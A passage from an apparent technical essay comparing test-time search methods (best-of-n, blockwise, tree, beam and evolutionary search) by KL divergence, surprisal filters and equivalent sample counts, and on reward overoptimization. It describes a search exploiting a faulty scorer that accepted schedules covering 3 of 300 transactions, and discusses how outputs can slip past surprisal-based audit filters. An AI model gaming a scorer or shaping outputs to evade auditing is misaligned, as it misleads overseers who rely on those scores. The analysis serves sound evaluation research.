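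Within that limit, the detection rate depends on the correlation between score and surprisal. Suppose again that the two are jointly normal, and that a filter flags the 1% of plain samples with the highest surprisal. If score and surprisal are uncorrelated, the filter also flags 1% of best-of-1,000 outputs, so a flag is no evidence of selection. With a correlation of 0.3 it flags about 8% of them, and with 0.6 about a third. With a negative correlation it flags fewer than 1%, even though the selection is equally strong.

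Evolutionary search is less straightforward, because re-prompting can move programs far from the usual answers to the original prompt. A filter that scores programs against that prompt might detect some of this movement, but Alon and Kamfonas and the Gemini paper both associate code with false alarms.

*Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) uses the same threshold rule to look for intrusions in computer logs. Its stated assumption is that attacks change the vocabulary, syntax and sequence of log entries, so a model trained on normal logs should give those entries lower probabilities. This is plausible for logs because an intruder's actions produce unusual entries as a by-product. But we have no comparable reason to expect low-probability text from a search that samples from the base model, unless the scorer happens to favour such text.

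### Image models and unfamiliar data

Research on image models found a related problem several years earlier. A common proposal was to train a model on ordinary images and treat any image with a low likelihood as unfamiliar. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. On average, the model assigned a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers, a kind of image absent from its training data, than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and the CIFAR-10 photographs 3.46, where a dimension is one colour value of one pixel and a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

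Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the average house number's log-likelihood was higher by about 3,300 bits, or 2,300 nats. The same happened with other pairs of datasets and with three types of model, including one that predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts tokens. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood. A filter that rejected only improbable images would have accepted the house numbers and rated them more normal than the training data.

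Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that the house numbers lie outside the typical set, the region from which nearly all of a model's own samples come. They illustrated this with a normal distribution in many dimensions. Its density is highest at the centre, but in 3,072 dimensions nearly all samples lie about 55 standard deviations away, because there is far more volume at that distance than near the centre.

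Their test replaces the one-sided threshold with a two-sided one. It averages the surprisal of a batch of inputs, subtracts the average for the training data and flags the batch if the difference exceeds a cutoff in either direction. It sets the cutoff using repeated draws from held-out data. With the CIFAR-10 model and a false alarm rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and 100% of batches of ten.

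A two-sided test still fails when familiar and unfamiliar data have the same average surprisal. For a model trained on photographs of celebrities' faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images peaked at nearly the same value as those of the faces. No threshold could reliably reject the CIFAR-10 images while accepting new faces. Another type of model separated the same data better, so success depends on the model as well as the data. Similarly, a two-sided test can't detect a search output with ordinary surprisal.

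Researchers still disagree about why unfamiliar images get high likelihoods. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, argue that a region can have a very high density but contain almost no probability if the data lie close to a low-dimensional surface. They propose measuring the local dimension as well as the likelihood. *Resultant* (2024) reviews other explanations, including one based on the simplicity of the images, which fails when the familiar and unfamiliar images are equally complex. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) mentions criticism of the typical-set explanation but reports good results for a detector based on it. Work on the problem continues, for example in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026). The argument about density and dimension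 doesn't carry over directly to text, because a language model gives each text an actual probability. But searches for high-likelihood text find repetitive loops, which are a similar case.

Another response is to compare two models. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) describes methods that divide an input's likelihood under a model of familiar data by its likelihood under a stand-in for unfamiliar data, such as background statistics or a general-purpose distribution. In this framework, using a plain likelihood threshold amounts to assuming that unfamiliar data are uniformly random. That assumption is roughly right for gibberish of a given length but wrong for fluent text.

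### Prompts and search outputs

The evidence from jailbreaks applies only partly to search outputs, because a jailbreak prompt is chosen by an adversary who may know about the filter and try to get past it. A tree search for good graph programs selects for passing a filter only if someone includes the filter in the search. A developer can do this accidentally by discarding flagged outputs and rerunning the search until something passes, since the combined procedure then selects for passing the filter as well as for a high score.

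An auditor of search outputs also has a better baseline than a chatbot's prompt filter, which has to tolerate a wide range of perplexities because prompts cover every subject and many languages. A search runs on a known prompt, so the auditor can draw comparison samples for that prompt alone. If the search ran many times, the auditor can also test a batch of outputs together, as Nalisnick and colleagues did with images. In the example with a correlation of 0.3 between score and surprisal, a single best-of-1,000 output has an 8% chance of being flagged, but the average surprisal of 20 outputs crosses a 1% threshold about 98% of the time. If the correlation is zero, a larger batch doesn't help.

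An auditor with access to the scorer has a much better test for best-of-n. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test for distinguishing two known distributions uses the ratio of their probabilities. For best-of-n that ratio is n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the answer's score quantile among plain samples, so the likelihood of the text adds nothing. An auditor who flags answers scoring in the top 1% of plain samples has a 1% false alarm rate and catches 15% of best-of-16 outputs, 63% of best-of-100 and nearly all of best-of-1,000, even when their wording is ordinary.

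## How many best-of-n samples is a sequential search worth?

The score test for best-of-n works because n alone determines how strongly the procedure selects. No single number does this for blockwise, tree and evolutionary searches, but researchers can ask which n would make best-of-n comparable to a given search. That n, the search's equivalent sample count, depends heavily on the measure used for the comparison. For one simple blockwise search, it is 4 by one measure and over 4 billion by another.

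### Four exchange rates

There are four natural ways to match a sequential search with best-of-n:

- Equal tokens: the n at which best-of-n generates as much text as the search.
- Equal KL divergence: the n at which best-of-n drifts as far from the base model on average.
- Equal density ratio: the n at which best-of-n can make some answer more likely by as large a factor.
- Equal score: the n at which best-of-n typically reaches as high a score.

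Blockwise best-of-4 with 16 blocks of equal length generates 64 blocks, as much text as four complete answers. Its KL divergence is at most 16 × (ln 4 − 3/4), or about 10.2 nats, and its density ratio is at most 4 per block, or 4¹⁶ for the whole answer.

| Yardstick | Value for the search | Equivalent n | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4 full answers | 4 | Exact |
| KL divergence | At most 10.2 nats | About 72,000 | Upper limit |
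| Largest density ratio | At most 4¹⁶ | About 4.3 billion | Upper limit |
| Score | Depends on the task and the scorer | Varies | Estimate from samples |

The token count is so much lower than the rest because an extra candidate costs only one block, not a complete answer.

The figures of 72,000 and 4.3 billion differ because the first is based on an average and the second on a maximum. For best-of-n with a large n, the average log density ratio is only about one nat below its maximum. In blockwise best-of-4, each block averages 0.75 nats below its maximum. Over 16 blocks, these shortfalls add up to 12 nats, a factor of about 163,000.

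Repeated blocks and tied scores lower both the true KL divergence and the true density ratios. An answer comes close to the full ratio of 4¹⁶, or 4.3 billion, only if each of its blocks is individually improbable and outranks every alternative. For example, suppose a faulty program consists of 16 blocks that each have a probability of 0.178 given the text before them, so the base model writes it about once in a trillion draws. Suppose the scorer also ranks each block, and the whole program, above every alternative. Best-of-72,000 returns the program about once in 14 million runs. The blockwise search returns it about once in 17,500 runs, because each block has a 54% chance of appearing among its four candidates. The two procedures have the same KL ceiling, but the blockwise search returns this program 800 times as often. The program's density ratio under that search is 57 million, still far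 below 4.3 billion.

To match the search on score, let w be the probability that one sample from the base model scores at least as high as the search's output. The equivalent number of best-of-n samples is 1/w. Reaching that score takes 1/w samples on average, and best-of-n with n = 1/w reaches it in about 63% of runs.

A randomized search returns different scores on different runs, so w varies. Averaging w over the runs and then inverting works better than averaging 1/w, because for continuous scores the average of 1/w is infinite even for a single plain draw. For best-of-n, the average of w is 1/(n+1), so inverting it recovers n almost exactly. But a few bad runs can dominate the result. A search that returns a median answer one time in ten gets a count of at most 20, however good its other outputs are. The count for the median run avoids this problem, but it is about 44% too high for best-of-n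 itself.

Unlike the other three counts, the equal-score count depends on whether the selection helped. If a blockwise search ranks unfinished programs by a meaningless number, its KL divergence can still correspond to 72,000 samples, but its final scores are no better than those of plain draws. The KL ceiling limits how high the score can go. If every run of the 16-block search reaches a certain score, plain draws must reach it at least once in 26,400 attempts on average. This follows from the inequality that turns the frequency of a yes-or-no property into a lower bound on KL divergence. If only half the runs reach the score, the minimum rate for plain draws falls to once in 2.8 billion attempts.

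### Scores that no plain sample reaches

When plain samples reach the score fairly often, an experimenter can estimate w by drawing a few thousand answers and counting how many reach it. If none of N draws does, w is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, so the equivalent count is at least about N/3. For example, if 8,000 draws all fail, the equivalent count is at least about 2,700 at that confidence level, but it could be 10,000 or 10 trillion.

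Importance sampling is one of two standard statistical methods that can go further without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. It draws answers from another distribution that reaches high scores more often. The tokenwise guided sampler suits this because its token probabilities are explicit. Each answer y that reaches the score is weighted by p(y)/q(y), the base model's probability divided by the sampler's, and the other answers count as zero. The average is an unbiased estimate of w if the sampler can produce every answer that reaches the score, but it can be very noisy. If the base model has two ways of reaching the score and the guided sampler almost never uses one of them, most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high.

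Splitting replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. Suppose a tenth of plain answers reach a first level, a tenth of those reach a second, and so on up to a sixth. The probability of reaching the sixth level is one in a million, but an experimenter who works through the levels may need only a few thousand draws. To get new answers at a given level, the software takes an answer that already reached it, cuts it at a random position and redraws the rest from the base model. It keeps the new version only if it also reaches that level. Splitting works poorly when very high-scoring answers have to be developed from answers with unremarkable scores, since the software discards those early.

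Fitting a curve to the highest scores in the sample and extending it takes the least compute of any method, but it is also the riskiest. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and the search's output lies 6 standard deviations above the mean. The true equivalent count is about a billion samples. An experimenter with 8,000 samples has about 11 scores above 3 standard deviations. If the experimenter fits an exponential tail to these scores, with the distribution's true slope at that point, the extrapolated count is 14 million, about 70 times too low.

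Errors in the other direction can be far larger. Suppose one program in a million exploits a bug and scores 20 standard deviations above the mean. The equivalent count is a million, but an experimenter who fits a normal curve to the ordinary scores will get a number with 89 digits. Some scores also have a hard maximum. In circle packing, where the aim is to maximize the sum of the radii of circles fitted into a square, a curve without a maximum gives finite counts even for impossible packings.

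### When selecting in steps saves exponentially many samples

The equal-token and equal-score counts can differ enormously when the score is a sum of separate parts. In the simplified model in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, for example, an answer consists of m independent symbols, and its score is the average of their scores.

Suppose an answer has 100 parts, the base model gets each part right half the time, and the score is the share of correct parts. Choosing the better of two candidates for each part raises the chance that it is right to 1 − 0.5² = 75%. The search then produces answers with about 75 correct parts, using as many tokens as two full answers. A single sample from the base model gets 75 or more parts right about once in 3.5 million attempts. With 200 parts, the search still uses the tokens of two full answers, but a single sample scores 75% or more only about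 once in 2.4 trillion attempts.

In general, let μ be the average score of a plain answer and ε the gain over it. Long answers nearly all score close to μ, for the same reason that long runs of coin flips come close to half heads. The number of whole answers that best-of-n needs for a gain of ε therefore grows exponentially with mε². If every part is simply right or wrong, stepwise selection needs only

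k = ln(1 − μ − ε) / ln(1 − μ)

candidates per part to reach the same gain on average, and m doesn't appear in this formula.

This example is simple enough to work out all four exchange rates. The 100-part search is worth 2 samples at equal tokens, 3.5 million at equal score, and about 1.3 million at equal KL divergence, which is 13.1 nats (using the best-of-n formula). The largest density ratio is 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, for an answer with every part correct. So the search needs far fewer tokens than best-of-n to reach the same score, but its KL divergence is roughly the same. According to the paper, this is because adjusting each symbol separately and adjusting the whole answer at once would give the same distribution if the best trade-off between score and KL divergence could be computed exactly. The two methods differ only in how many samples they need to get close to that distribution.

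The saving is possible only if a scorer can judge each part as soon as the model writes it and the parts don't undo each other's gains. According to the paper, a real language model violates the independence assumption, and real scores are almost certainly not additive. In the graph-writing task, an edge that looks good when the program adds it may form a forbidden loop with a later edge. If partial programs carry no information about the final score, selecting among them gains nothing.

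Response length is close to the favourable case, because every block adds to it and a scorer can predict it fairly well. When Mudgal and colleagues used length as the score, blockwise best-of-6 achieved about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. The KL values fit the formulas, since best-of-50 has 2.9 nats and each best-of-6 block adds at most 0.96, so about three blocks are enough to match it. For helpfulness and summary quality, however, blockwise search did not match ordinary best-of-k in their experiments. Their scorer for partial answers was also weaker there, picking the preferred response in 63% of held-out helpfulness comparisons, compared with 71% for the ordinary reward model.

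*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a comparable theoretical result for beam search on a prompt with one best answer of L tokens. If the least likely token of that answer has probability 1/C under the base model, the probability that a plain draw produces the whole answer can be as low as C⁻ᴸ, so the equivalent count can grow exponentially with length. The paper's beam search estimates token probabilities by sampling, drops tokens that rarely appear and keeps the b most probable partial answers. Its token budget grows roughly as b·L³·C. In simulations with a success probability of 0.8 per step, best-of-n deteriorated quickly as answers got longer, but beam search did not. With that probability per step, a 50-step answer has an equivalent count of about 70,000.

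The theorem makes the strong assumption that, at every length, the beginning of the best answer is more probable than any other text of that length. Greedy decoding would therefore find the best answer without a search if the software could read the exact token probabilities. The exponential saving arises because the software in this setting can only draw samples. The result therefore has little bearing on searches for answers that score well but are improbable under the base model.

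He and colleagues also find that more efficient search doesn't reduce the loss caused by an imperfect scorer. Their bound on the lost reward includes the risk of losing the best answer during the search, plus the term 2√(C̄ε²), where C̄ is one over the base model's probability of the best answer and ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on plain samples. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with ε² = 0.01, the error level in their simulations, the bound is uninformative once C̄ exceeds 25. Drawing more samples or widening the beam doesn't reduce this term, and a lower bound of the same form shows that such losses do occur on some problems. They arise from the density ratio, because a search that can make the best answer C̄ times as likely can do nearly the same for an answer that the scorer overrates.

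### Tree search and best-of-n with equal compute

*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares a tree search with best-of-128, using the same number of tokens for each. The tree search starts with 128 partial answers, each a quarter of the maximum length. It keeps the best 32, samples four continuations of each, and repeats this until it has 128 complete answers, from which a reward model picks one. GPT-4 judged the two methods' outputs on 100 prompts from each of several datasets, with three runs per prompt, and picked the tree search output in roughly 60 to 65% of comparisons.

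With 8 candidates per layer, the tree search used 6.3% of the compute of best-of-128 and still won 55% of comparisons against it. Taken at face value, this means the search matched or exceeded the quality of best-of-128 with only as many tokens as 8 samples. But the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the result is within two standard errors of a tie.

Most of the advantage seems to come from the scorer. Qiu and colleagues scored partial answers by summing the log-probability ratios between a second model, fine-tuned on human preferences, and the model it started from, with more weight on early tokens. When they used an ordinary reward model instead, the tree search was only very slightly better than best-of-128. Reward models are trained on complete answers, and in these experiments their scores for partial answers correlated little with the final scores. The comparison also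 measures quality by GPT-4's preferences, which neither procedure optimized directly, so it doesn't show how many best-of-n samples would match the tree search on the reward model's own score.

On grade-school mathematics problems, the tree search's advantage over best-of-128 depended on the length limit. With at most 192 tokens and a scorer trained to grade individual reasoning steps, the tree search solved 51% of problems and best-of-128 solved 44%. With 384 tokens, the tree search solved 96% and best-of-128 solved 97%. The base model could already finish most solutions within the longer limit, so early selection could add little.

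### The cost of evolutionary search in tokens

Studies of evolutionary search usually compare methods that generate the same number of programs. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) does this for a very simple search. In each round, the model proposes 64 or 512 edits to the best program so far, and the best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as well. The control, repeated sampling, draws the same number of edits to the original program. Over three runs per method, hill sampling did best on circle packing and on a problem posed by Paul Erdős about the overlap between a function and its complement. On a third task, about sums and differences of finite sets, the methods did not differ significantly.

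Beck and colleagues' best circle packing had a total radius of 2.635983, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635863, and took 14 rounds of 512 programs. They conclude that archives of earlier programs and special measures for diversity are unnecessary in their experiments. But according to their summary, *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) finds some components of the software around the model useful and others inconsistent, and recommends dividing the budget adaptively among several set-ups.

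Matching by the number of programs is fair only if every program uses about the same number of tokens. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM Research, 2026) tested this by replaying the logs of 600 runs, 40 for each combination of five tasks and three evolutionary methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve). Each run had 200 iterations with gpt-5-mini. Two of the tasks are mathematical. One is circle packing, and the other is the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points in a triangle such that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. The other three are computer systems tasks: scheduling requests to language models (PRISM), planning data transfers (Cloudcast) and scheduling database transactions. The control for each task was 8,000 programs that the model wrote independently from the task description alone.

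Generating an evolved program took an average of 23,000 tokens with OpenEvolve, 27,000 with EvoX and 34,000 with AdaEvolve. Generating an independent program took between 4,100 and 6,000. The ratio ranged from 4.6 on circle packing to 7.2 on transaction scheduling and averaged 5.7, so a comparison with equal numbers of programs gives evolution roughly six times the tokens of independent sampling. This difference arises mainly because an evolutionary prompt contains the current program and part of the archive, both of which grow during the run. Matching the number of model calls instead of programs doesn't remove it, because later calls also have longer prompts.

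To compare the methods at equal token budgets, Oved and colleagues plotted each run's best score against the number of tokens used. They divided a fixed budget among parallel runs and calculated the expected best result. Independent sampling got as many draws as the same budget allowed. The table gives the range over the three methods. A ratio of 1.05 means that evolution's score was 5% higher. The last two columns are about independent sampling. One gives the gain from the final doubling of the number of samples, and the other gives a calculation from the published figures that appears in the next subsection.

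| Task | Score ratio, equal programs | Score ratio, equal tokens | Gain from last doubling | Doublings to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.37% | 15–18 |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 3.63% | Up to 1.4 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 0.00% | No estimate |
| Transaction scheduling, after audit | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 0.44% | 5–9 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38% | About 1 or fewer |

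At equal tokens, evolution's lead was 5% or less for 12 of the 15 pairs of task and method. One of the 12, OpenEvolve on Cloudcast, was statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The other three pairs were all on the Heilbronn problem, where the lead was 23 to 28%. Oved and colleagues suggest that this problem allows a long series of improvements, so editing a good program keeps making it better. That resembles the favourable case in the additive theory, where each selection preserves earlier gains.

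Before the audit, AdaEvolve had by far the largest lead over independent sampling, scoring 5.06 times as high on transaction scheduling. The scorer rewarded schedules that finished quickly but didn't check that they included every transaction. The winning program scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions, one from each of three workloads. Correcting for tokens did not change this lead, because the search found the exploit early, using few tokens.

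To remove such programs, the researchers reran candidates and credited each run only with its best program that placed every transaction. They excluded three runs whose top programs all used the exploit, and applied the same check to independent samples. AdaEvolve's lead at equal tokens fell from 5.06 to 1.02, and OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winning programs placed every transaction. The scorers for Cloudcast and PRISM also accepted some faulty programs.

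The exploit shows how misleading an equal-score count can be when the score is wrong. It scored 21,277, which is 5.06 times the best independent program's score and implies that program scored about 4,200. None of the 8,000 independent programs matched the exploit, so its equivalent count is probably above 2,700. A curve fitted to the ordinary scores would give a far higher count, but the data don't show how often the base model would write the exploit by itself.

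### From score margins to sample counts

A 5% lead in score can be worth very few extra samples or a huge number, depending on how fast independent sampling is still improving. On Heilbronn, the last doubling of the sample size raised the best score by 1.37%. If every further doubling added another 1.37%, sampling would need about 15 doublings to make up a 23% lead and 18 to make up a 28% lead. That would take it from 8,000 programs to between 300 million and 2 billion.

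This calculation illustrates the equivalent count but doesn't measure it. Gains usually shrink as a sample grows. If each doubling's gain were 5% smaller than the last, sampling would need about 32 doublings to close the 23% lead. If each were 10% smaller, the gains would add up to only about 13%, and sampling would never catch up. Sampling could also catch up much sooner if the model occasionally wrote a program based on a better idea.

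The same arithmetic gives the last column of the table, where the tasks rank differently than they do by percentage lead. On Cloudcast, a 5% lead is worth about 1.4 doublings, or 2.6 times as many samples. On transaction scheduling, leads of 2 to 4% are worth between 5 and 9 doublings. On circle packing, the lead is at most 4%, but the last doubling added nothing, so the calculation gives no finite number of doublings. Researchers compete over much smaller differences on this task, and Beck and colleagues' record exceeds AlphaEvolve's result by less than 0.005%. Oved and colleagues write that the evolutionary advantage "largely vanishes" at equal token budgets, which describes the ratio of scores. The number of samples best-of-n would need to match the evolutionary score can still be very large.

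One objection to the study is that evolution was still improving when the comparison stopped. The 8,000 independent programs used 28 to 48 million tokens per task. The evolutionary runs for each pair of task and method used 194 million on average, so the comparison covers only about a fifth of those tokens. Oved and colleagues acknowledge that this favours sampling and call their margins lower bounds.

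The comparison by number of programs limits how much this could matter within the recorded runs. Evolution's full 8,000 programs led the same 8,000 independent ones by 9% on average, compared with 7% at equal tokens. Giving sampling enough extra tokens to match evolution's full budget could not lower its best score, so evolution's lead on Heilbronn would be at most 31 to 33%. Neither comparison covers longer runs, where evolution might keep improving after sampling has levelled off.

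The study also favours evolution by using, for each budget, the number of parallel runs that turned out best, which someone starting a new search would not know. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. On PRISM, with about a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. On Cloudcast, EvoX ranked last of the three methods with a single run and first with 40, although part of this reversal may come from a program that misreported its costs. Even on one task, then, a search method is not worth a fixed number of best-of-n samples, because that number also depends on how the user divides the budget among runs.

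The results also depend on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution led by 17 to 26% on Heilbronn and by 1 to 7% on circle packing, similar to the earlier results. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, its average lead on the three systems tasks was 30% at equal tokens. On Cloudcast, after the same audit, evolution led by 53 to 59% with Gemini, compared with at most 5% with gpt-5-mini.

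## What does the gap between proxy and true score show?

KL divergence, surprisal and equivalent sample counts don't measure whether anyone wanted the search's output. To check this more directly, an experimenter can have a better judge score the outputs, then compare this gold score with the proxy score that the search optimized. The gap is the proxy score minus the gold score, once both are on a common scale. In the example with programs A, B and C, best-of-4 raises the mean proxy score by 0.71 over the base model and lowers the mean gold score by 0.02, so the gap grows by 0.73.

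### The 2022 experiments

Gao and colleagues made this comparison systematically in 2022, with models of the GPT-3 generation. Their gold scorer was a 6-billion-parameter reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. A smaller language model wrote 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair to the same prompt, and the gold scorer marked the better answer in each. The researchers trained proxy scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimized for each proxy's score and recorded the gold score along the way. To make the scores comparable, they shifted them so that the base model averaged zero, and rescaled each proxy to match the gold scorer's confidence on held-out pairs.

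For best-of-n, one large pool of answers gives the whole curve. Suppose the pool has N answers, sorted from the lowest proxy score to the highest. If someone picks n of them at random, the chance that the i-th answer is the best of those n is

C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The average of the gold scores with these weights is an unbiased estimate of the gold score of best-of-n, for every n up to N.

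With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β·ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. In both curves, α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly they give way to losses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base model's level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak is at 4 nats (about 150 samples), the gold score returns to its starting level at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at e times the distance of its peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

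Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) before running the experiment with n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), so the second experiment tested the curve's prediction. The curve for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably wrong for very small divergences.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores held up for longer. The amount of training data also mattered, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The base model's size mattered less than one might expect. A base model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly as large.

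### Why KL divergence can't compare methods

KL divergence predicted fairly well when the gold score would peak within one method, but not across methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same rise or fall in gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute this to how the two methods move away from the original model. Best-of-n always samples from the original model, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning modifies the model produced by the previous step, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

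The proxy score was a better common axis for comparing the two methods. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, the methods looked much more alike, although not identical. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores and later reached a higher peak.

They also tried to limit the divergence by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score, which widened the gap. Its effect on the gold score was about the same as stopping training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

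People would like to reuse thresholds, but a limit of 10 nats that may be sensible for one method and one scorer doesn't carry over to a blockwise or tree search. Gao and colleagues fitted no curve for such searches, so we can't tell from their results whether the true score of a blockwise search has already peaked at 20 nats.

### How much optimization the scorer's training data can support

The 2022 experiments left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, in a revision of September 2026, proposes a formula for it. The model behind the formula is simple. Every possible answer has an independent gold score from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The scorer learns from M comparisons, and the optimization has a KL budget of K nats. The average gain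 in gold score is then at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

The first half, σ√(2K), is the limit that Mroueh proved for best-of-n. The second half comes from counting the answers in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so its expected score is the average. No procedure can do better than always returning the best of those 2pM answers.

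The best of m answers scores, on average, at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. For any positive t, the exponential of t times the largest deviation from the mean is at most the sum of the corresponding exponentials for all m answers, each of which averages e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the largest deviation averages at most (ln m)/t + tσ²/2. Setting t = √(2 ln m)/σ minimizes this expression and gives the bound.

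Adding data raises the maximum gain slowly because the gain depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8σ and 300,000 allow at most 5.2σ, so 500 times as much data raises the maximum by 37%. The formula also suggests a KL budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller budget leaves information in the data unused and a larger one can't increase the gain further.

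The formula describes a plateau, whereas Gao and colleagues observed a decline. The proof that the ceiling is nearly attainable uses a proxy equal to the expected gold score given all the comparison data. With this proxy, the selected answers have the same average proxy and gold scores however strongly the search selects, so extra optimization does no harm. A growing gap is therefore a sign that the scorer is overconfident about the answers the search picks, since limited information alone would not produce one.

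To test the formula, the researchers used a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and formed up to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest gold score at any n. This peak grew in line with √(ln M). The fit explained 97 to 99% of the variance when the labels were exact, and 95 to 96% when random noise had reversed a third of them. Fits with M or √M were much worse.

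The experiment varied M and took the best n each time, so the reported fits test only the data half of the formula. Over this range, √(ln M) is also hard to distinguish from ln M. With the smallest proxy, they explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variance, respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant, and with noisy labels ln M did slightly better. The researchers also replaced best-of-n with a softer method that reweights the same pool of answers by their proxy scores, and the results barely changed. Both methods draw only on complete answers from the base model, so neither resembles a search that selects repeatedly.

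### Selection bias in beam search

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) applies similar mathematics to one selection step of a beam search. A beam of width k extends each of its k partial solutions in k ways, giving n = k² candidates. In the paper's model, one candidate is on a correct path, and the other n − 1 are wrong and all worse by the same amount, Δ. Each candidate's score is its quality plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ.

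The search looks at the highest scores, and the wrong candidates have n − 1 chances at a lucky error. By the bound above, with m = n − 1, the best-scoring wrong candidate beats its true quality by about σ√(2 ln(n−1)) on average. The correct candidate is a single draw, so its expected error is zero. Its advantage survives if

Δ > σ · √( 2 ln(n−1) ),

and solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

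n̂ = 1 + exp( Δ² / (2σ²) ).

Because the ratio Δ/σ appears squared in an exponent, small improvements in the scorer have large effects.

| Δ/σ | Largest useful pool | Beam width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |
| 4 | 2,982 | 54 |

The approximation is rough for small pools. With 16 candidates, it puts the bonus for the luckiest wrong one at 2.3σ, while the exact average is 1.7σ. Dalal and colleagues describe their limit as conservative because a real beam keeps k candidates instead of one and the pool may contain several correct paths.

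A more serious problem is that Dalal and colleagues expect search beyond n̂ to do worse than a single sample, which doesn't follow from their assumptions. If one candidate in 16 is correct, a random pick finds it 6% of the time. With Δ = σ, where the largest useful pool is supposedly 2.6, picking the top score finds it about 26% of the time. As long as Δ is positive and the noise is the same for all candidates, the top-scoring candidate is always more likely to be correct than a random one. The threshold n̂ is the point at which the highest-scoring wrong candidate outscores the correct one on average. Such noise inflates the top score, but selection does worse than a random pick only if the scorer's errors differ between correct and wrong steps, for example by favouring the wrong ones.

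Experiments by Dalal and colleagues show how much the scorer matters. They ran beam search on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic, using three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared two scorers: the model's own perplexity, which gave more predictable reasoning a higher score, and a process reward model, a network that estimates whether each step in a solution is correct. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

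| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

With perplexity as the score, widening the beam did not help one model, and the other two lost 5.4 and 3.9 points. With the process reward model, all three gained between 3.4 and 8.9 points. The individual changes are uncertain because, assuming the results at the two widths are independent, the loss for Llama is about 1.5 standard errors and each gain is about 2. The contrast between the scorers is more convincing, since widening the beam worked better with the process reward model for all three models.

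The losses fit the earlier finding that beam search can select wrong steps that the model gives too high a probability. But likelihood can be a useful score for models trained directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) proves that searching for likely text under such a model is equivalent to searching on a reward that the training implies, and reports that a simple beam search improved the model's answers. The implied reward is still a proxy and has its own errors.

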